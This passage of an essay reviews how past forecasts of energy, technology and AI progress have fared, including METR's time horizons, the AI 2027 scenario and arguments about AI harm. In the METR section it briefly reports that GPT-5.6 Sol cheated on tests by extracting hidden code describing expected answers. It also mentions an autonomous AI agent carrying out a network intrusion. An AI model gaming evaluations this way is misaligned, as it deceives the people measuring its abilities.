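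Karnofsky and Luu also had different purposes. Karnofsky was answering people who say that futurists can be ignored because they have always been wrong, so he needed to show only some clear successes among the failures. Luu wanted to know which ways of predicting work, so that he could judge people who use similar ones today. A forecaster who got a third of bold predictions right would be enough for Karnofsky's purpose but would still disappoint Luu.

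Whether a success rate is good depends on how likely the events seemed beforehand. If only one in ten inventions that people were discussing in 1967 arrived by 2000, then a list on which 45% arrived is very informative. A reader could have used it by treating "very likely" as "about even", but it would have badly misled anyone who took its confidence at face value. The evidence on futurists mostly fits this pattern, in which forecasts are a fine source of ideas but a very poor source of probabilities.

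Luu thinks bad predictors apply one big idea, such as exponential growth or quantum mechanics, to subjects they know superficially and don't study their past errors, while good predictors know a field deeply. But he admits that he chose his successful examples from memory because they had done well, so he could not count the deeply informed people who were wrong. His highest score, 100%, went to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bets against other people's rash predictions. That is a good way to win bets, but winning them is weak evidence that anyone can foresee something new.

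Karnofsky also argued that many of the old predictions were casual remarks, while recent forecasts about advanced AI are based on large surveys and reports that took thousands of hours. More work should remove careless mistakes. But William Ascher found that core assumptions matter more than elaborate methods, so the extra work may improve accuracy less than Karnofsky's comparison suggests.

### Energy forecasts missed in both directions

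Forecasts of energy use in 2000 show that a whole profession can work hard and still make the same mistake. Craig and colleagues reproduce a graph from a US Department of Energy review that summarizes dozens of projections from the 1970s. Actual use in 2000 was at the very bottom of the projected range. Anyone who had used the spread of expert opinion to measure the uncertainty would have thought this outcome barely possible.

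The physicist Amory Lovins, whose forecast was not in that review, got total US energy use almost exactly right. He argued in the 1970s that the United States could prosper on a "soft path" of efficiency and renewable energy. In a later survey of energy experts, those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave his analysis the lowest possible grade for quality, and those who favoured conservation gave it nearly the highest. But Lovins forecast that energy use would be falling by 2000, when it was actually rising by 1.7% a year, and he included no nuclear power in the mix, when it actually supplied 22%. He was right about efficiency but wrong about how the country would produce its energy, and scoring only the total would miss that error.

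Forecasts of solar power went wrong in the opposite direction. For years, the International Energy Agency's main scenarios showed annual additions of solar capacity levelling off or growing slowly. They actually rose from less than 20 gigawatts in 2010 to roughly 600 in 2024. Each new edition started from a higher point and then flattened again, which looks like assumption drag. The agency replies that its scenarios show what follows from particular policies and are not forecasts. That is a reasonable defence of one edition, but it is weaker after a decade of errors in the same direction, because by then readers could expect governments to extend their support for solar power.

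The US government's energy statistics agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), has made both kinds of error at once. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025*, completed in February 2026, compares the agency's past projections with what happened.

| | Actual outcome compared with EIA's main projections | EIA's main explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | Lower | New efficiency rules, slower growth after 2008, the pandemic |
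| Coal use | Fell faster | Cheap gas, later environmental rules |
| Oil and gas production | Higher | Better drilling and fracturing |
| Wind and solar power | Higher | Falling costs, repeated extensions of tax credits |
| Nuclear power | Close | Plants closed or stayed open by individual decisions |
| Electricity prices | Close or slightly lower | Cheaper gas and renewables offset other costs |

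Much of this comes from the assumption in EIA's main projection that current laws will not change and that tax credits will end on schedule. Congress and regulators have usually made energy rules stricter, so the projections of energy use are too high. Congress has also kept renewing the credits for wind and solar power, so the projections for those sources are too low. Assuming that nothing will change tends to overstate demand for what people already use and understate the growth of what might replace it. The history of failed shortage forecasts therefore does not show that forecasters always expect too much growth.

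EIA also publishes a case that assumes abundant oil and gas and faster technical progress, but in some years actual gas production exceeded even that. The wider range was still too narrow because EIA had based it on the same expectations about drilling.

### Three ways to extend the same data

People who extend a trend have to choose its shape, and early data rarely show which shape is right. Suppose a company sells 100,000 of a new kind of heater in the first year, then 120,000, 144,000 and 173,000 in the next three years. The table extends those sales, in thousands, in four ways. An S-curve, the logistic curve that Hubbert used for total oil production, rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling.

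| Year | Linear: add 24 a year | Exponential: add 20% a year | S-curve, ceiling 2,000 | S-curve, ceiling 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 124 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 148 | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| 3 | 172 | 173 | 173 | 173 |
| 10 | 340 | 620 | 540 | 610 |
| 20 | 580 | 3,800 | 1,400 | 3,300 |
| 30 | 820 | 24,000 | 1,900 | 11,000 |

In the first four rows, even the straight line stays within about 3% of the others, which is within the error of many sales figures, so all four forecasters could truthfully say that their curve fits the data. But after thirty years, the highest forecast is 29 times the lowest.

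More data rule out the straight line first, because by year 10 it is far below the other curves. The exponential and the S-curves take longer to tell apart, and the best clue is the growth rate. In year 10, sales on the S-curve with the lower ceiling grow by about 16%, down from 20% at the start, so a careful observer might notice the slowdown. On the S-curve with the higher ceiling, sales still grow by 19.5%, and one bad winter could hide or imitate a change that small.

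Growth can slow well before it reaches a known ceiling. Electricity's share of American energy, for example, fell below Starr's trend long before that trend reached 100%, the highest share possible. To estimate where growth will level off, a forecaster needs information from outside the series, such as how many homes could use the heater and what else they might buy.

Kurzweil still prefers the exponential. He accepts that any one technology follows an S-curve, but expects another to take over as it levels off, so that progress as a whole continues to accelerate. Computing did pass from vacuum tubes to transistors to chips in roughly this way. But the argument depends on a successor arriving on time, and past successors don't guarantee the next one. He has also applied it where the data gave little support. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and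 would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. Luu gives the actual rates as about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, with no sign of acceleration. By 2016 Kurzweil expected the same milestone around 2029, about eighteen years later than he had first forecast.

Luu thinks forecasters would have done better if they had understood the mechanism behind the trend. When Kurzweil was predicting ever faster growth in computer performance, chip engineers already expected trouble, because smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed without extra heat. Undergraduates were learning about this problem in class, though it wasn't visible in the curve of past performance.

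### When trends hold

Some trends have lasted for decades. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of making an aeroplane fell as a factory built more of them. What people now call Wright's law is that the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If *x* is that total and *C*₁ is the cost of the first unit, the cost of the next one is

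*C* = *C*₁*x*^(−*b*),

and each doubling cuts the cost by a share equal to 1 − 2^(−*b*). For solar panels that share has been roughly 20%. A product that costs $100 today would then cost $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $11 after ten, by which time the world would have made about a thousand times as many.

The main alternative to Wright's law is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, however much people produce. The two can be hard to tell apart. If total production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by about 11% a year, and either law fits. Their predictions differ when total production grows more slowly. If a doubling starts to take eight years, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall by less than 3% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 11%.

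In 2013, Béla Nagy and his colleagues tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four others on the costs of 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each law only to the data available by some past date and comparing its predictions with the later costs. Wright's law did best, but Moore's was close behind, because production of most of the technologies had grown exponentially. *Forecasting Technological Innovation* (2012), a conference paper, also reports that hindcasts based on production were more accurate than those based on time, and that this held for random subsets of the technologies.

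In 2022 Rupert Way and his colleagues used this approach to make forecasts with probabilities, after checking it against the history of more than fifty technologies. They also looked at 2,905 projections from energy and climate policy models of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. The cost actually fell by about 15% a year, which adds up to about 80% over the decade, compared with 23% for the average projection. Extending the earlier cost trend would have been far more accurate than most of the detailed models.

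Wright's law may also explain why such errors last. If a modeller expects few new solar panels, the law implies that panels will stay expensive, and high prices are a reason to expect few new panels. Because each mistake supports the other, a model that contains both looks consistent.

These successes have limits. Wright's law predicts cost from production, so somebody still has to forecast production. Higher production lowers costs, but lower costs also raise sales, so a government that doubles production through subsidies can't be sure that costs will fall by the usual amount. The tests cover technologies that people kept making and measuring for years, which probably leaves out many that never became cheap. Knowing the future price of solar panels also isn't enough to predict how many countries will close their coal plants.

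Nuclear power is the best-known example of a failed forecast. In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission published projections based on past growth in electricity use and optimistic estimates of reactor costs. Utilities placed early orders at a loss, with government help, partly because of such forecasts. According to Craig and colleagues, reactor costs did not fall as predicted, and by the 1980s American orders for new reactors had stopped.

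## What do forecasts of AI progress assume, and how have they done?

Most forecasts of harm from AI begin with a forecast of capability, such as the year an AI system will be able to replace a software engineer or a researcher. The first such forecasts were decades too early, and people still cite them as a reason to ignore new ones. But in the past five years, several groups of forecasters have underestimated AI progress.

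### The first predictions

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

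Muehlhauser (2016) read many of these predictions in their original context and concluded that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers exaggerate it. The most notorious example is a 1970 article in *Life* magazine that quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article got at least one basic fact wrong, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". The famous optimists were also unrepresentative of their field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within twenty years, and 42% thought it would take more than fifty.

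Some earlier forecasters believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. They treated one measurable skill as a stand-in for general intelligence. Current forecasts also use a stand-in, though a much broader one.

### METR's task horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the task horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon doesn't measure how long the AI works, which is usually much less.

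METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on every task several times and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR first put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 137 minutes. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread, gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Those two values imply that *b* is about 0.8. GPT-5 would then have about a 66% chance on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour one. To reach 99%, the task would have to be about half a minute long.

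METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that a 50% horizon doesn't mean a model has a 50% chance of succeeding on every task of that length. In METR's tests on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

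The first paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) published new estimates in January, based on 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time was now 196 days for the whole period, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Some of the apparent speed-up since 2023 came from the change of tasks, which lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%.

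METR fits an exponential because a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date, both fitted the data up to March 2025 much worse. It rejects an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. That is a good reason not to guess at a ceiling, but early data can't rule one out, just as it couldn't for the heater sales.

### From twelve hours to a working month

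METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours. The number of doublings between them is

log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8.

At 89 days per doubling, that takes about 11 months. At four months per doubling, a rate that several forecasters now use, it takes 15 months. At 207 days, close to the average rate since 2019, it takes 26 months.

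The starting point is also uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The table shows how many months after February 2026 the horizon would reach 167 hours, starting from each end of that interval and from the central estimate.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 207 days |
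|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5.1 | 15 months | 20 months | 34 months |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 11 months | 15 months | 26 months |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 4 months | 5 months | 9 months |

The dates run from June 2026 to December 2028, and every one of them assumes that the growth rate won't change.

Since May 2026, METR has warned that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or longer, and used estimates for the rest. A forecast of when models will reach 167 hours therefore extends the trend to tasks about ten times as long as METR could reliably measure.

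Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated such attempts, and considered neither number reliable. The gap between them is more than four and a half doublings, or about 18 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

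METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make all the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. An error of the same factor in every horizon would not affect the doubling time. An error that grew with task length would, and this could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

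In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, METR reported new measurements that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but they did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, although the best models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this work in a year.

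### Test tasks and real work

Forecasters who use METR's trend to predict when AI will automate research assume that progress on tests carries over to real work. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the measurements to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR also points out that its tasks come with clear instructions and need no background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time.

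OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) uses evidence from inside the company to estimate how often its agents completed research tasks on their own. The first two rows of the table give its figures. The last two are rough calculations that fit a METR-style curve to those figures and assume the tasks are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
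| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the horizon for real work is several times shorter than METR's, but at the 50% level it doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's trend. At the 80% level it hardly changed, so agents got better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

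This helps explain why people disagree about the same data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) focuses on 80% success. Naam uses a broader index of test scores to estimate that METR's 80% horizon would have been 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times the central estimate for real work at OpenAI, so the estimate for real work must be about 12 minutes. He concludes that real progress is far slower than the well-known charts suggest.

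His comparison shows that a METR horizon is not the length of job a company can safely hand over to an agent. The comparison is weaker evidence about the rate of progress. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation well outside the range METR trusts. Researchers also tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Some real tasks are also impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If nobody can do 15% of a company's tasks, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

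### AI 2027 and accelerating growth

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and machines far more capable than people follow within months. The group also published a timelines model, so readers can check its assumptions as well as judge whether the story is believable.

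One part of the model extended METR's trend until it reached the level of a "superhuman coder". The authors gave roughly equal weight to a plain exponential and to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, *n* doublings on the faster curve take

*T*(1 − 0.9^*n*)/0.1 months.

The total never exceeds 10*T*, however large *n* gets. The table starts from a horizon of 12 hours and a first doubling of four months.

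| Horizon | Doublings | Months at a constant rate | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 15 | 13 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 30 | 22 |
| 100 working years | 14.0 | 56 | 31 |
| Unlimited | Infinitely many | Never | 40 |

The curves are only two months apart at the first milestone, so early data can hardly tell them apart.

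The forecast assumed acceleration for two main reasons. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so later doublings may require fewer new skills than early ones. AI systems would also speed up the research that improves them, an effect the model included separately.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model. He argued that the faster curve had little evidence behind it, that it fitted METR's past data badly, and that a graph the authors had circulated didn't show the curve their model used. He also found that the answer barely depended on how capable AI was at the start. The formula shows that the choice of curve largely settled the date. If the starting horizon were 12 minutes instead of 12 hours, AI would reach a horizon of a working year about two years later than in the table at a constant four months per doubling, but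 only about eight months later on the faster curve.

Eli Lifland, a co-author, agreed with several of the criticisms and corrected the model, which then gave somewhat later dates. He still thought there were good reasons to expect acceleration, and that a flawed but explicit model was more useful than unexplained intuition. titotal had shown that the data didn't favour the faster curve, but not that growth will stay at a constant rate, so it was still reasonable for Lifland to expect acceleration.

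Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead have since become more critical of the method themselves, writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon, if any, would let a company replace its programmers, and people disagree strongly about whether growth will accelerate. In April, Kokotajlo had already lowered his own estimate of the required horizon from three years to one, at 80% reliability, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings from his forecast, or more than six months at his preferred rate. The three now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, which is closer to what they want to predict but harder to measure.

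Early progress was slower than *AI 2027* predicted. The scenario predicted that by August 2025 the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. The best actual score was about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, so models had made roughly half the predicted gain. In the same forum discussion, a commenter noted that the scenario's faster curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year, but no model that METR had measured by then came close to that.

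In February 2026 the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that progress on the measures they could quantify had been about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, events predicted for autumn 2027, thirty months after publication, would take 46 months and happen in early 2029. This calculation assumes a constant pace, but the scenario's central claim is that progress will speed up.

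Nine months later the authors thought that AI was speeding up research more than the scenario had predicted for that date. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that progress there was about twice as fast as in earlier years. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that if METR is right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

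All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of it before 2029.

The February grade compares public results from 2025 with many separate predictions. The November estimate covers only the speed of research at one company in late 2026, and outsiders can't check much of the evidence for it. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping. It also quotes a sceptic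 who found too much missing from the report. The estimate is worth taking seriously because METR's staff saw the data, but a reader has less reason than Lifland and his colleagues to move a forecast by several years because of it.

Faster research now also doesn't guarantee that research will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop with three steps: better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Progress accelerates only if each round improves AI enough to make the next round faster. He thinks the METR report is strong evidence for the first step. For the second, it rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would have prevented a doubling of speed, but a shortage could still limit progress later. He therefore expects automated research much sooner than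 he did before, but is only moderately more confident that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

These forecasters have revised their dates in both directions within two years, so Ascher's assumption drag doesn't describe them. They instead risk reacting too strongly to the latest result. The dates matter less than the assumption behind them, that AI will speed up its own development with no serious bottleneck. That assumption has more support now than when titotal criticized the model, but most of the support comes from a single report.

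### Forecasters who expected too little

In August 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI test scores. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, they expected 57%, and the best score was 68%.

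The Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern on a larger scale in a tournament it held in 2022, mainly to compare estimates of the risk of human extinction. The tournament also included questions that would resolve within a few years. The participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. When the institute scored the early answers in 2025, both groups had underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given slightly under a 10% chance to the results that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and specialists about 25%.

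One of the questions was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The specialists' Brier score of 0.84 was slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.95, but both were far worse than the 0.25 for answering "50%". The same rapid improvement in language models caused nearly all of these misses, so they are closer to one large mistake than to many small, independent ones.

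*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on the institute's newer panel is still substantially underestimating progress. Even researchers who study the subject full time have been surprised. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times, while METR's range starts at 1.3.

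Superforecasters usually do well by starting from base rates and expecting slow change, an approach that would have helped Ehrlich in 1968. With AI, this meant extending a slow trend just as progress sped up. Companies also work to raise their scores on a benchmark once it becomes well known, so a forecaster who extends the old trend is assuming that developers won't change their behaviour.

But high benchmark scores are easier for AI to achieve than most of what people care about. Developers can train a model on thousands of problems that resemble a mathematics test, while a hospital or ministry may take years to change how it works. Forecasters who underestimated test scores haven't necessarily underestimated AI's effects on the economy or the harm it will do.

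### Will developers run out of text?

Some people expect a shortage of inputs to slow AI progress. Language models learn from text, and the supply of text is limited. In October 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026, and out of low-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

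Text, unlike coal, can be reused, including by other developers. "Running out" of it means that one training run would use all the text available, so the next model couldn't learn from a larger collection.

In 2024 Epoch revised the forecast, estimating the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to use the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032. The stock had grown beyond the high-quality text counted in 2022 mainly because researchers had learned to use more of the text that existed, much as mineral reserves grow when miners learn to extract more of the ore. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to train models as well as selected books and articles did, and a model could learn from the same text several times.

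As with Jevons's coal, the date depends much more on growth than on the size of the stock. Meta trained Llama 3, which it released in April 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch estimated that the largest training sets were growing 2.4 times a year. The time until one training set equals the stock *S*, in trillions of tokens, is

ln(*S*/15)/ln(2.4) years.

That gives 2.2 years for a stock of 100 trillion tokens, 3.4 years for 300 trillion and 4.8 years for 1,000 trillion, so a tenfold difference in the stock moves the date by only 2.6 years. Growth continued at the assumed rate for at least a year. In April 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times as many as Llama 3, although earlier AI models had written some of that text.

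The 2022 forecast extrapolated trends and assumed fixed technology. It included the caveat that better use of data could change the result, and the use of data did improve. Developers also partly replaced human text with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeded. This needs little new human text, but it works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. That may be one reason why METR's November results were weaker on tasks that need judgement. A shortage of human text could therefore slow progress in some skills while others keep improving quickly.

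### Will the electricity run out?

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity, and that the digital economy would use half of it within a decade. Jonathan Koomey, one of the three reviewers of old energy forecasts, checked the claim with colleagues at Berkeley Lab. They estimated the internet's share at about 1%, and later work put the share for all office and network equipment at about 3%. Among other errors, Huber and Mills had greatly overestimated how much power each computer used. In 2010 data centres used about 2% of American electricity.

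Huber and Mills started from a figure about eight times too high, then extended a trend without allowing for more efficient machines. Efficiency improved so much that the world's data centres did more than six times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only about 6% more electricity, according to a 2020 study that Koomey co-wrote.

Within a few years, efficiency was no longer keeping up with demand. Berkeley Lab estimates that American data centres used 76 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2018 and 176 in 2023, when they accounted for 4.4% of the country's use. That is growth of 18% a year, partly because of chips for AI. The lab projects 325 to 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, which implies growth of 13% to 27% a year. The International Energy Agency's main projection in 2025 had data centres worldwide more than doubling their use by 2030, to 945 terawatt-hours.

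These projections start from much better measurements than the 1999 claim. Their weak point is the estimate of how many data centres companies will build. In 2025 Koomey and his co-authors warned that developers often ask several utilities about the same project before choosing a site. If three utilities each add it to their forecasts, it is counted three times. Treating every request as a firm plan is similar to expecting every country that could build a nuclear bomb to build one. More efficient chips may not lower total electricity use, because the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency leads to greater use, could apply to computing.

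People who expect electricity to halt AI progress also assume that companies won't find or pay for other ways to supply it. In 2024, Epoch examined electricity supply along with limits on chips, data and communication between machines. It concluded that by 2030 a company could probably train a model with about 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, if it was willing to spend enough.

Even a firm limit on electricity would not stop progress at once. Epoch estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown by a factor of four to five a year. It also estimates that better methods have halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months, which has the same effect as multiplying computing power by another 2.8 a year. If computing power stopped growing and methods kept improving at that rate, progress would continue at about two-fifths of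 its present pace. It would slow further if researchers need ever larger experiments to find better methods, which Davidson considers possible.

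## What do forecasts of harm from AI assume, and how have they done?

How much harm AI causes will depend on what it can do, who uses it, what it is trained to pursue, and how well everyone else prepares. Even forecasters who could perfectly predict what AI will be able to do would have to make assumptions about the other three factors, and forecasters often leave these assumptions unstated.

### From capability to catastrophe

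An AI system might be capable enough to help someone shut down a country's hospitals. For misuse of the system to cause a catastrophe, someone who intends mass harm has to gain access to it, the hospitals' defences have to fail, and the damage has to spread faster than people can repair it. The danger could also come from misalignment, where the system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In that case no attacker needs access, because the system is already running on its developer's computers.

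If the chances of these steps over ten years are 50% for access, 20% for a serious attempt, 10% for failed defences and 10% for a failed response, the chance of catastrophe is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

Someone who thinks each step is twice as likely will get 1.6%, sixteen times as much. Moderate disagreements about each step can therefore produce a very large disagreement about the total. The forecaster must also estimate each probability assuming that the earlier steps have happened. An attack strong enough to break through a hospital's defences will probably also be harder to contain, just as a flood that disables one reactor pump is likely to disable its backup.

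At every step, a forecaster who holds technology or behaviour fixed can make the risk look too small or too large.

| Step | Assumption that understates the risk | Assumption that overstates it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Only a few rich companies will ever be able to build such a system | Nobody will restrict access |
| Intent or misaligned goals | Systems that behave well today will behave well when they are more capable | Everyone able to cause mass harm will try, or training methods won't improve |
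| Failed defences | Defences that stop today's attacks will stop tomorrow's | Defenders won't use AI themselves |
| Failed response | Governments will have as much time as they had with earlier technologies | Nobody will react to early damage |

The step about intent repeats the main mistake in the nuclear forecasts, which assumed that countries able to build a bomb would want one. But this step applies only to harm that people intend. Misalignment could cause a disaster that no one wants, so the small number of would-be mass murderers doesn't reduce that risk.

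Some harm doesn't fit this chain. Lawfare points out, for example, that AI could destabilize nuclear deterrence even if nobody misused it and no system failed. A government that feared AI could find its hidden missiles might keep them ready to launch at shorter notice, which would increase the danger of nuclear war.

### Innovation on both sides

Forecasters of famine and shortage who held technology fixed were usually too gloomy, because the innovations they ignored, such as fertilizer, better wheat and horizontal drilling, mostly increased supply. With AI, innovation produces both the hazard and much of the defence, so holding technology fixed can lead to too much alarm or too little, depending on which kind of progress the forecaster leaves out.

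Suppose criminals make 100 serious attempts a year to break into hospital networks, and 1% succeed. AI might let them make 1,000 attempts a year. It might also help hospitals find their own weaknesses first, cutting the success rate to 0.1%. The table shows the number of successful attacks a year.

| | Defences stay the same | Defences improve tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts stay the same | 1 | 0.1 |
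| Attempts grow tenfold | 10 | 1 |

A forecaster expects ten successful attacks when allowing only for better attackers, but one in ten years when allowing only for better defenders. If both sides improve equally, the rate of successful attacks stays the same in the long run, although the hospitals may suffer many more of them for some years if the attackers improve first.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe a precedent in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They write that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years. Anyone could download them, but defenders gained more because they knew their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in the internet's early years, computer worms did billions of dollars of damage and fifteen-year-olds brought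 down leading shopping sites before security caught up.

An attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that innovation can help both attackers and defenders. OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reprints the company's statement that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole intrusion, and that the company detected and analysed it largely with AI. But according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face had to use Chinese models for this, because the US government had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit what their models could do in cybersecurity. The limits were meant to hinder attackers, but they also prevented a victim from using these capabilities. A forecast of harm therefore has to predict who will be allowed to use the best models, as well as how good those models will be.

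### The case for adaptation

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case that society will have time to adapt. By "normal" Narayanan and Kapoor mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They treat inventing new AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products as separate stages, each with its own speed limit. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines.

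They expect AI to spread slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. One company's tool for detecting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators add further delays. Organizations will also try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a robot that breaks traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would not be put in charge of a factory.

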